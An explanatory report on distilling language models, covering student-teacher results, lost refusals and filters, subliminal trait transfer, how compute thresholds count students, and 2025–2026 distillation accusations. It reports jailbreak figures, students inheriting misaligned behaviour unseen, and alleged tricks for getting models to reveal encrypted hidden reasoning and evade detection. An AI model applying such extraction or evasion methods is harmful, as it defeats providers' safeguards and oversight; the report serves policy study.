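The smallest students also learned slightly more from a teacher with 3 billion weights than from one with 72 billion, but the 7-billion-weight student scored 6.6 points higher with the larger teacher. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students lack knowledge of the subject, because a small model specialised in maths had less trouble with the long traces. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a strong teacher's traces can be in a style that is hard for a small student to learn.

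The gap is fairly easy to reduce. When Li, Yue and colleagues gave the 3-billion-weight student one long trace for every four short ones, it scored 45.9, better than with either kind alone. More data may also help. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight student learned from R1's long traces well enough to score 83.9% on MATH-500, but it had 800,000 samples. The two studies also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the extra data.

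The best teacher for a particular student may be a smaller model, which a compute threshold is less likely to cover. *OpenThoughts* (2025) compared several teachers and found that QwQ-32B produced better students than R1, by an average of 1.9% on coding and 2.6% on maths. R1 itself scored higher than QwQ-32B on most of the tests, including by 23% on a set of difficult engineering entrance exam questions.

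### Coding agents and students that surpass their teachers

Some students got worse when they were trained to copy a stronger teacher. *SWE-OPD* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on a 27-billion-weight model's attempts at 5,000 programming tasks, including failed and unfinished ones. The student's scores on three benchmarks fell from 57.9 to 54.8, from 35.9 to 34.5 and from 43.0 to 40.5.

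The failed attempts may have contributed, but removing them isn't always enough. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) had several commercial models solve Python problems and kept only the solutions that passed hidden tests. Student models that could already program well gained nothing from imitating these solutions, or got worse. They improved through reinforcement learning on the same verified work, with test results as the reward.

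On-policy distillation also did better than copying in *SWE-OPD*. A likely reason is that a coding task takes many steps, over which a copying student's errors compound. On-policy distillation improved Qwen3.5-9B and could also improve a larger coding model, GLM-4.5-Air, but the larger model's training collapsed with KL(q, p), the loss that had worked for Qwen.

DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student started from a base model that had not been trained to reason at length, so it had much to gain from R1's examples. The 2026 students could already program well, and copying another model may have disrupted methods that worked. If that explanation is right, simple imitation will help less as open models improve, and developers will need methods that let the student practise.

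In experiments by Busbridge and colleagues, some students predicted text better than the teachers they learned from, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. The fitted formula does not reproduce this result, because it adds only positive terms to L_T. The experiments measured prediction of ordinary text, and sometimes the teacher was smaller than the student, so the result doesn't mean that a small student can surpass a frontier model in general.

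Gudibande and colleagues expected the teacher's ability to set a rough upper limit on what a student can learn by imitation. Reinforcement learning with automatic tests has no such limit, because a student's program can pass the tests even if the teacher could not have written it. DeepSeek's researchers trained their students without reinforcement learning but said that adding it could improve the students substantially. A regulator therefore can't treat the teacher's test results as an upper limit on what later versions of the student can do.

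### Refusals and filters

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run separate programs that filter requests and answers. A student can learn to refuse if its training data includes refusals, but it cannot learn the filters, because they stay with the provider.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports how R1 answered 1,120 safety test questions with and without its filter, as judged by another model. R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions without the filter and 8.5% with it. When the researchers added jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get round a model's refusals, the figures were 85.9% without the filter and 4.3% with it. Anyone who runs a student of R1 would have to supply their own filter.

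The student also does not get the training that produced the teacher's refusals. DeepSeek trained R1 partly with a safety reward model, which was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The distilled students had no reinforcement learning stage, so their safe behaviour could come only from R1's samples and their base models.

Refusals did carry over to some extent in the 2023 experiments by Gudibande and colleagues. When given prompts that often lead a model to write offensive text, student models trained on more ChatGPT data gave less toxic answers, because in copying ChatGPT's style they had also learned to decline as it does. However, avoiding offensive language is much easier than recognising a request for dangerous technical help, so the result is weak evidence about whether more serious safeguards carry over.

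The choice of prompts probably has a large effect on what the student learns. General conversations include some requests that the teacher refuses, but a student trained only on maths problems would see hardly any refusals. It might also lose some of its base model's safeguards, since DeepSeek's researchers warn that further fine-tuning can compromise a public model's protections. An authority that approved Developer A's model because of its safeguards would therefore need to test B's student separately.

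### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that nobody can see in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves owls, then ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They train a student on the numbers without showing it the owl instruction. The student then names owls when asked about animals and mentions them in answers to everyday questions.

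Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount d, which gives it a preference for owls. A student with the original weights then trains to match the teacher's outputs on some unrelated text. If training minimises the squared difference between their outputs, the first step changes the student's weights by about

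s = η JᵀJ d

where J describes how the outputs on that text change with the weights, and η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's shift is

d · s = η ‖J d‖²

This cannot be negative, so the first step never moves the student away from the teacher's shift, whatever the text is about. The calculation applies only if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues also found no transfer between models that started from independently chosen weights, which suggested that a shared starting point might be necessary.

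Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it isn't, although it makes the effect much stronger. They trained small language models on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. They then counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. The last column shows the median increase for those students only, so it overstates the typical effect.

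| Relation between teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
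| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Part of the signal was how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues generated random sequences that kept only these frequencies. The sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models. Researchers still disagree about how the rest of the transfer works. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes two explanations. In one, the transfer comes from the places in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would choose different continuations. In the other, training installs a single direction in the student's internal activity.

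On-policy distillation also transfers preferences, even though the student writes the text itself. Tang and colleagues removed text that mentioned the animal the teacher preferred, but the student still learned the preference from the teacher's probabilities. A few hundred different text samples, each used several times, had about 90% of the effect of 20,000. When the researchers also removed animal names from the loss, the effect fell sharply but did not disappear.

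Animal preferences are harmless, but *Subliminal Steering* cites studies in which students also acquired misaligned behaviour from their teachers. A developer therefore cannot rely on reading or filtering the training data to keep out a teacher's unwanted traits. In-house distillation probably carries the greatest risk, because the teacher and student may share a base model. Developer B would usually start from a different base model, so number sequences like these would probably have much less effect. Ordinary text could still pass traits on. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed from one model family to another through filtered prose.

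## How training-compute thresholds count a distilled model

A compute threshold applies to a total number of operations, so whether it covers a student model depends on which operations are counted. Existing thresholds generally don't count Developer A's training run toward Developer B's total, although that run is usually the only item large enough to put the student over the threshold.

### A worked example

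In a dense language model, every weight takes part in processing every token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation for the training compute of large dense models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. When the model processes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more operations per weight. Generating text doesn't adjust the weights, so it takes about 2 × P × D operations.

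Suppose B trains a student with 30 billion weights and then distils a teacher with 500 billion:

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Train the student on 15 trillion tokens of general text | 6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Generate 10 billion tokens of answers with the teacher | 2 × 500 billion × 10 billion | 1.0 × 10²² |
| Train the student on those answers | 6 × 30 billion × 10 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ |
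| Total | | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |

The total is just over a quarter of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the distillation steps account for 0.4% of that total. Ten billion tokens is a generous amount, since the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used for its students would have to average 12,500 tokens each to reach it. To cross 10²⁵ FLOP through distillation, B would need about 6 trillion tokens of answers, more than 600 times the ten billion counted here.

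If the teacher also learned from 15 trillion tokens, its own training took 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and including it brings the combined total to nearly five times the threshold. A teacher that uses only some of its weights for each token, as many large models do, would need proportionally less compute for training and generation.

### What counts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, as amended to 27 July 2026, still presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). According to the Commission's *Recital 111* page, this total includes "synthetic data generation" as well as pre-training and fine-tuning. This matters for distillation because a teacher model's answers are synthetic data.

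Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data is publicly accessible. This includes rejected answers, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If B kept only one answer in ten, generation would take 10²³ FLOP, but the total would still be only 2.8 × 10²⁴. If the answers are already public, B can leave out the compute that produced them, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text.

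B may not know the size of A's model, but the guidelines allow a 30% error in the overall estimate. Generation is such a small part of the total that B could misjudge the size of A's model by a factor of ten and stay well within that margin.

The guidelines exclude the teacher's own training, listing "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the items that developers need not count. The Commission gives no reason, but counting this compute would produce odd results. The total for a weak student with 1 billion weights would include its teacher's 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the law would presume that the student was among the most advanced models.

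The list also excludes compute used to train reward models, so B could probably leave out the training of a teacher that only graded the student's attempts. The compute used for the grading itself should still count, since developers must generally include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

Lawyers may disagree about how to count compute when a company distils its own model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) concludes that the original model's compute counts when a developer makes a smaller variant by distillation or by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. One passage in the guidelines gives this some support, because it treats whatever a provider does after its main pre-training run as further development of the same model and names distillation as a technique that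 makes models hard to separate. But the exclusion for parent models applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the company would not add the teacher's compute even if the two counted as the same model.

A student model that a company distills from its own teacher might still keep the teacher's systemic-risk status as a version of the same model. That argument does not apply to Developer B's student, because Developer B is a separate company. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

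Parts of the Act still apply to B if it offers the student in the EU. A model normally counts as a general-purpose AI model if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train. For this lower threshold, developers count only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. The Commission's consultation draft had proposed 10²² FLOP (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025).

B's student exceeds 10²³ FLOP by a factor of 27. B must therefore document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation duties do not apply if B releases the model free of charge under an open-source licence that meets the Commission's conditions. B does not have the extra duties for models with systemic risk.

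Even the lighter duties may not apply if B starts from an open model that another company trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer who modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Suppose B downloads a 30-billion-parameter model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and trains it further only on the teacher's answers. A third of the original compute is 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 500 times what B's training uses. The teacher's compute isn't counted, because B is modifying the downloaded model.

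The one-third figure is only an indication of whether a modification meets the underlying test, which is a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The student models in *s1* and *LIMO* did well in competition maths after training on about a thousand examples, so the Commission could argue that a small distillation run meets this test. In the guidelines, the Commission expects few current modifications to exceed the one-third figure.

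### What counts in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, applied to models whose training took "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. Training the student model in the worked example takes one thirty-seventh of that. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the order did not address the reuse of existing models, and that it was unclear whether even ordinary fine-tuning counted. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to define the technical conditions for reporting, but had not done so when they wrote. Those definitions could have settled both questions.

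California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. A covered model with smaller changes would have counted as a "covered model derivative". Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that distilled models could have fallen under one kind of derivative, a copy with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning".

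That reading is doubtful because the definition requires "a copy of a covered model", and B's student is not a copy. The reading would fit better if a developer removed some of a covered model's weights and then used distillation to restore the model's performance.

A May 2024 draft of the bill came closer to covering students. It applied to any model trained with enough compute to be expected to have "similar or greater performance" on benchmarks than a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. A very capable student might have qualified, but B could have argued that its performance came from the teacher's answers and not from the amount of compute. Legislators dropped the performance wording from the final bill.

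California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in 2025, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Its count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The total for a student built on an open model therefore includes that model's compute, but the definition does not mention compute used to train the teacher or generate its answers. By contrast, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 named distillation.

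### Routes below the threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos consider a developer that has a model below the threshold and wants to sell a stronger one. The developer could train a larger model, cross the threshold and accept the duties that follow. It could also use the existing model as a teacher and try to get the same improvement with less compute. Or it could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only a student that falls below the threshold.

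Besides distillation, two reinforcement learning techniques also use existing agents to train new ones. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new agent, which can go on to surpass them. Reincarnation uses earlier agents to train a new one more quickly. These techniques matter most when the teacher is itself below the threshold, because a student that only imitates its teacher rarely becomes much stronger than it.

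Pistillo and Villalobos note that the plan to distil from an unreleased teacher depends on how thoroughly authorities verify reported compute and look for models that developers keep in-house. Under a training licence, the developer would need approval for the teacher even if it didn't plan to release it, so it would have to hide the training run.

EU law is less clear, because most duties begin when a company places a model on the market. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before release. But the European Commission considers a model on the market if a company uses it for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A regulator could argue that producing a student model for sale is such a process.

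Developer B doesn't need a hidden teacher, because Developer A openly sells access to one.

Pistillo and Villalobos also examine fine-tuning, and their result shows that a compute-based rule can easily miss distillation. They calculate that a model needs 14.4% more training compute to reduce its prediction error by 2%, the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable, so they would ignore fine-tuning that takes less than 15% of the original compute. When B starts from the downloaded model, training on the teacher's answers takes 0.07% of the original compute. B would be far below the 15% threshold even if the student became much better at reasoning, because the calculation measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it solves problems.

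A third technique, model expansion, adds untrained weights to a trained model and then trains the enlarged model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training a model of that size from scratch. A developer could combine expansion with distillation, for example by enlarging an open model before training it on a teacher's answers.

Thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses to answer requests, which is higher for a student that writes long reasoning traces. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can cut the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. The possible reduction is larger in maths and coding.

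The measurements come from models that generated many answers and kept the best, so they may not carry over to long traces. The developer also pays for the extra compute every time someone uses the model, which gets expensive with many customers.

### Testing the tenfold estimate

Pistillo and Villalobos base their estimate that distillation saves up to about ten times the compute on results from 2023 and earlier:

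| Student or method | Comparison | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Size, compared with BERT | 1.7 times |
| TinyBERT | Size, compared with BERT | 7.5 times |
| Orca (13 billion weights) | Training compute, compared with ChatGPT | 10 times |
| MiniMA | Compute used to distil it from LLaMA2-7B | 50 times |
| MiniLLM | Training compute for equal performance | 2.5 times |
| Kickstarted agents | Training steps for equal performance | 9.6 times |
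| Reincarnated agents | Compute to match the earlier agent | 10 to 15 times |

The useful comparison for a threshold is between the compute used to produce a student and the compute needed to train an equally capable model from scratch. The figures for DistilBERT and TinyBERT are comparisons of size, not compute. Pistillo and Villalobos reason that if a student can be ten times smaller than its teacher, a developer can use up to ten times less compute. But compute also depends on the amount of training data.

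A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one, as two examples in the European Commission's guidelines show. One model has 3.8 billion weights and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The other has 600 million weights, less than a sixth as many, but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1.7 times as much compute.

The Orca figure does compare compute, but it would be a tenfold saving only if Orca were as capable as ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues found that other models distilled from ChatGPT in the same year had copied its style without matching its knowledge or coding ability, so a claim of equal ability needs strong evidence. The MiniMA figure has the same limitation.

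The MiniLLM result is the most relevant because it compares distilled language models with ordinary ones that perform equally well. The best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. The kickstarting and reincarnation results also compare models at equal performance, and their savings are close to tenfold or higher. However, they come from reinforcement learning agents, which are trained very differently from a language model that learns from trillions of tokens of text.

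Whether the saving is 2.5-fold or tenfold affects how one would classify the student in the worked example, which took 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With a tenfold saving, it would be as capable as a model trained from scratch with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. With a 2.5-fold saving, the equivalent is 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies. Lowering the threshold by the size of the saving would depend on this very uncertain number, while regulating every student of a teacher above the threshold would not require estimating it.

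The saving also depends on whose compute one counts. If B downloads a base model that took 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, its own training run on the teacher's answers uses 1/1,500 as much compute, but the student's cumulative compute hardly changes. A tenfold figure greatly understates what B saves by using other companies' models, and it may overstate the compute that went into the student's abilities in ways a cumulative count would miss.

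### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept most of these criticisms, because some mistakes in a first filter are acceptable if a later stage corrects them. Pistillo and Villalobos describe thresholds as a way to pre-select potentially dangerous models for closer attention, and the European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

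EU law has a good procedure for models that the threshold includes by mistake. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can present evidence that the model is not among the most advanced. If the Commission agrees, the company no longer has the systemic-risk duties.

A dangerous student below the threshold is harder to deal with, because its developer has no duty to notify anyone. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include compute, the number of weights, and the quality or size of the training data. The quality of the data could therefore count towards designating a student trained on carefully selected answers from a teacher. But the Commission would first have to learn that the student existed and gather evidence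 about it.

The standard for designation also changes over time. A model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission expects this level to rise as models improve, so a student that equals last year's leading model may fall short even if it can give the same dangerous help that justified regulating that model.

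A compute threshold is most likely to miss models from developers who have a reason to avoid scrutiny. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, argues that the EU threshold encourages companies to optimise their models to stay below it without necessarily making them less dangerous. Distillation is one way to do that. A draft law that Chinese scholars published in 2024 would make avoidance harder, because it lists scale of use as well as compute and number of parameters. A student model trained with little compute could then be regulated once enough people used it.

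The EU may also come under pressure to raise its threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A threshold of 10²⁶ would spare many ordinary models the systemic-risk duties. It would also let a developer train a student with up to 37 times as much compute as in the worked example without triggering the presumption.

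## Accusations of distillation between rival developers, 2025–2026

Since January 2025, American developers and officials have accused eight Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun, Z.ai (Zhipu), Xiaomi and SenseTime. These are the best-known real cases of what Developer B does, although none involved a training licence. The accusers describe fake accounts, prompts and traffic in detail, but outsiders can check little of it. None of the accusations includes a measurement of how much the accused models gained.

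### OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. It performed about as well as ChatGPT and other leading American chatbots and seemed to have cost far less to make. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then accused DeepSeek of distillation. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had noticed people taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024 and believed these people were linked to DeepSeek. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published the account records behind these claims.

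In April 2025, the US House select committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had very probably used distillation to copy leading American models. The committee relied partly on OpenAI, which had told it that DeepSeek employees got around OpenAI's protections to extract reasoning, so the finding added little independent evidence for OpenAI's accusation, though it did give it more political weight.

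DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of its paper on R1. The researchers said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly.

The denial fits the published method, in which R1 learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. But an outsider cannot confirm it, because DeepSeek released R1's weights without the data that could show what they trained on. OpenAI has also not published its records, which could show what DeepSeek employees collected.

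### Three American companies in February 2026

A year later, OpenAI repeated its accusation in a memo to the same House committee. According to the online law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had developed methods to get around its access restrictions and collect outputs systematically. *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026), an AFP report published by Free Malaysia Today, quotes OpenAI's complaint about "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities American developers had built. In the same month, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described similar attempts to extract abilities from Gemini.

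Anthropic's accusation of 23 February gave more detail. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and divided the exchanges among three companies:

- MiniMax had over 13 million, mostly about coding agents and the use of software tools.
- Moonshot had over 3.4 million, on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer.
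- DeepSeek had over 150,000, on reasoning, grading and answers to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it through proxy services, which resell access from large pools of accounts. Anthropic says it identified all three companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

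Anthropic's evidence differs between the three companies. In DeepSeek's case, groups of accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and the metadata led to particular researchers. Metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. It also saw nearly half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

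If accurate, the links to named employees are strong evidence of who sent the requests. Anthropic did not publish the metadata, so readers have to trust its matching. The change within 24 hours shows that someone wanted the newest model's outputs, but a reseller's ordinary customers could produce the same pattern. The change supports the accusation against MiniMax only together with the other indicators.

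### Alibaba and Kimi K3

In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts the alleged campaign at 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is more exchanges than Anthropic had attributed to all three companies combined in February.

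The accusation became public through a letter that Reuters had seen. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that Alibaba had not answered their request for comment. They quote Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic later accused as well. Tian called the accusation an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and said that developers across the industry use distillation to compress models. Neither point is about whether Alibaba used the accounts.

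On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. According to *China says AI progress driven by 'self-reliance'* (Gokce, 2026), he said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation and switched rapidly between ways of reaching the model to avoid detection. China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the country's AI progress came from its own scientific and technological strength, and objected to what it called the politicisation of trade and technology.

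Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also reports that several AI experts criticised the officials for offering no evidence, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

Given those dates, Fable's public version could not have supplied data for K3's pre-training, which takes far longer than two weeks. It could still have supplied data for fine-tuning just before release. Fine-tuning can work with about a thousand examples, which a large network of accounts could collect in hours. Xian's reply therefore answers the claim that K3 is basically a copy of Fable, but it does not rule out the narrower accusation that K3 was fine-tuned on Fable's outputs.

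Moonshot itself also denied that K3 was a product of distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that he could not yet judge whether OpenAI's models had also been used as teachers, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

### The American security agencies' advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI jointly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling U.S. companies' models on an industrial scale. The agencies wrote in their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that the campaigns had begun by late 2024. They said the six companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models,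 probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

The advisory goes further than the accusing companies had. It calls distillation the core of the accused companies' development strategy, and it names the teacher models and often the student models. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and a significant amount of Fable 5 data for K3. StepFun allegedly distilled Claude and GPT-5 models to improve the coding and agentic abilities of its Step 4 model. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of data obtained by distillation.

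The dates in the part about DeepSeek are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. V3 first appeared in December 2024 and R1 a month later, so the original versions could not have learned from any of these three models.

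Later versions explain some of this. DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for updated models, releasing a new R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. DeepSeek could have trained V3.2 on outputs from GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5. V3.1 came out two weeks after GPT-5, which left time for a little fine-tuning at most. But the later versions don't explain the stated period, because nobody outside Anthropic could have distilled Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. Either the campaign lasted until at least the autumn or the list includes models that DeepSeek did not use.

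Other entries are also imprecise. "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano" are not OpenAI product names and probably refer to small versions of GPT-4.1. The Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released under a licence that does not forbid training on its outputs. Such slips make it unwise to use the advisory as a precise record of which models were distilled from which. They don't show that the main accusation is false, and the agencies may have good intelligence that they can't publish.

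China's commerce ministry said the agencies' claims had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*.

### Anthropic's report on seven laboratories

Later in September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven laboratories. The table compares its exchange counts with those from February.

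| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
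| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | – |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover different periods, so they don't show how fast the activity grew. Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The prompts made Claude write out its reasoning between markers before answering, and Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

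The report also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' requests to Claude and collecting exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and showed customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. DeepSeek allegedly did the same for selected users of coding tools such as Claude Code.

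If this is true, some customers' impressions of Kimi and DeepSeek were based on Claude's responses, and no distillation was needed to produce them. A benchmark run through one of these companies' services could have the same flaw. Tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem, so they are the better basis for judging what a student model learned.

Claude's API hides the model's full reasoning and gives customers a coded reference to it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full reasoning. Z.ai allegedly used Claude to clean up reasoning traces it had already captured, putting 770,609 exchanges through this step in ten days. Xiaomi replayed its own users' coding sessions to Claude and saved the responses as training data.

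The claims against MiniMax and SenseTime concern resellers. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to run a proxy service offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that it did so to collect training data. That is plausible, but a company could also run such a service simply to profit from reselling popular American models.

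Anthropic says that it identified the laboratories with high confidence. It describes their methods at length but seldom explains how it connected the traffic to a particular company, which it had done more fully in February. Its report also doesn't confirm the government's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Fable data, and is somewhat at odds with it. Anthropic says that the campaigns targeted Opus models, and that only one misuse case of any kind involved Fable or the more advanced Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable that it describes is by Z.ai, which wanted the model's cyber abilities and gave up when the safeguards interfered. Anthropic may have kept other evidence private.

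### OpenAI on Moonshot, and the claims about GPT-6 Astra

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of trying to extract hidden reasoning from its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July and says that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or accessing stored conversations. One method, similar to what Anthropic describes, was to copy encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and ask the model to decode it.

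OpenAI's published figures are much smaller than Anthropic's. Around the peak on 24 and 25 July, over 4,000 users sent about 16,000 requests that fitted the extraction pattern. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but was not sure that all the operators were a single actor. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI did not give a success rate or say how many users had links to Moonshot or which models they had targeted. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) adds that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

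A further accusation, for now the weakest of them, came in October. The Information, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. According to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, none of the three companies had confirmed this, and nobody had published logs, account records or training data that would prove it.

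### What the evidence establishes

Several accusers reached similar conclusions, which is some evidence that those conclusions are correct. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, yet both connect Moonshot with attempts to recover hidden reasoning in summer 2026. But the accusers' findings aren't fully independent. Both companies share information with other developers and with the government, and the advisory does not separate what the agencies found themselves from what the companies told them, so the three accusers may be relying on some of the same records.

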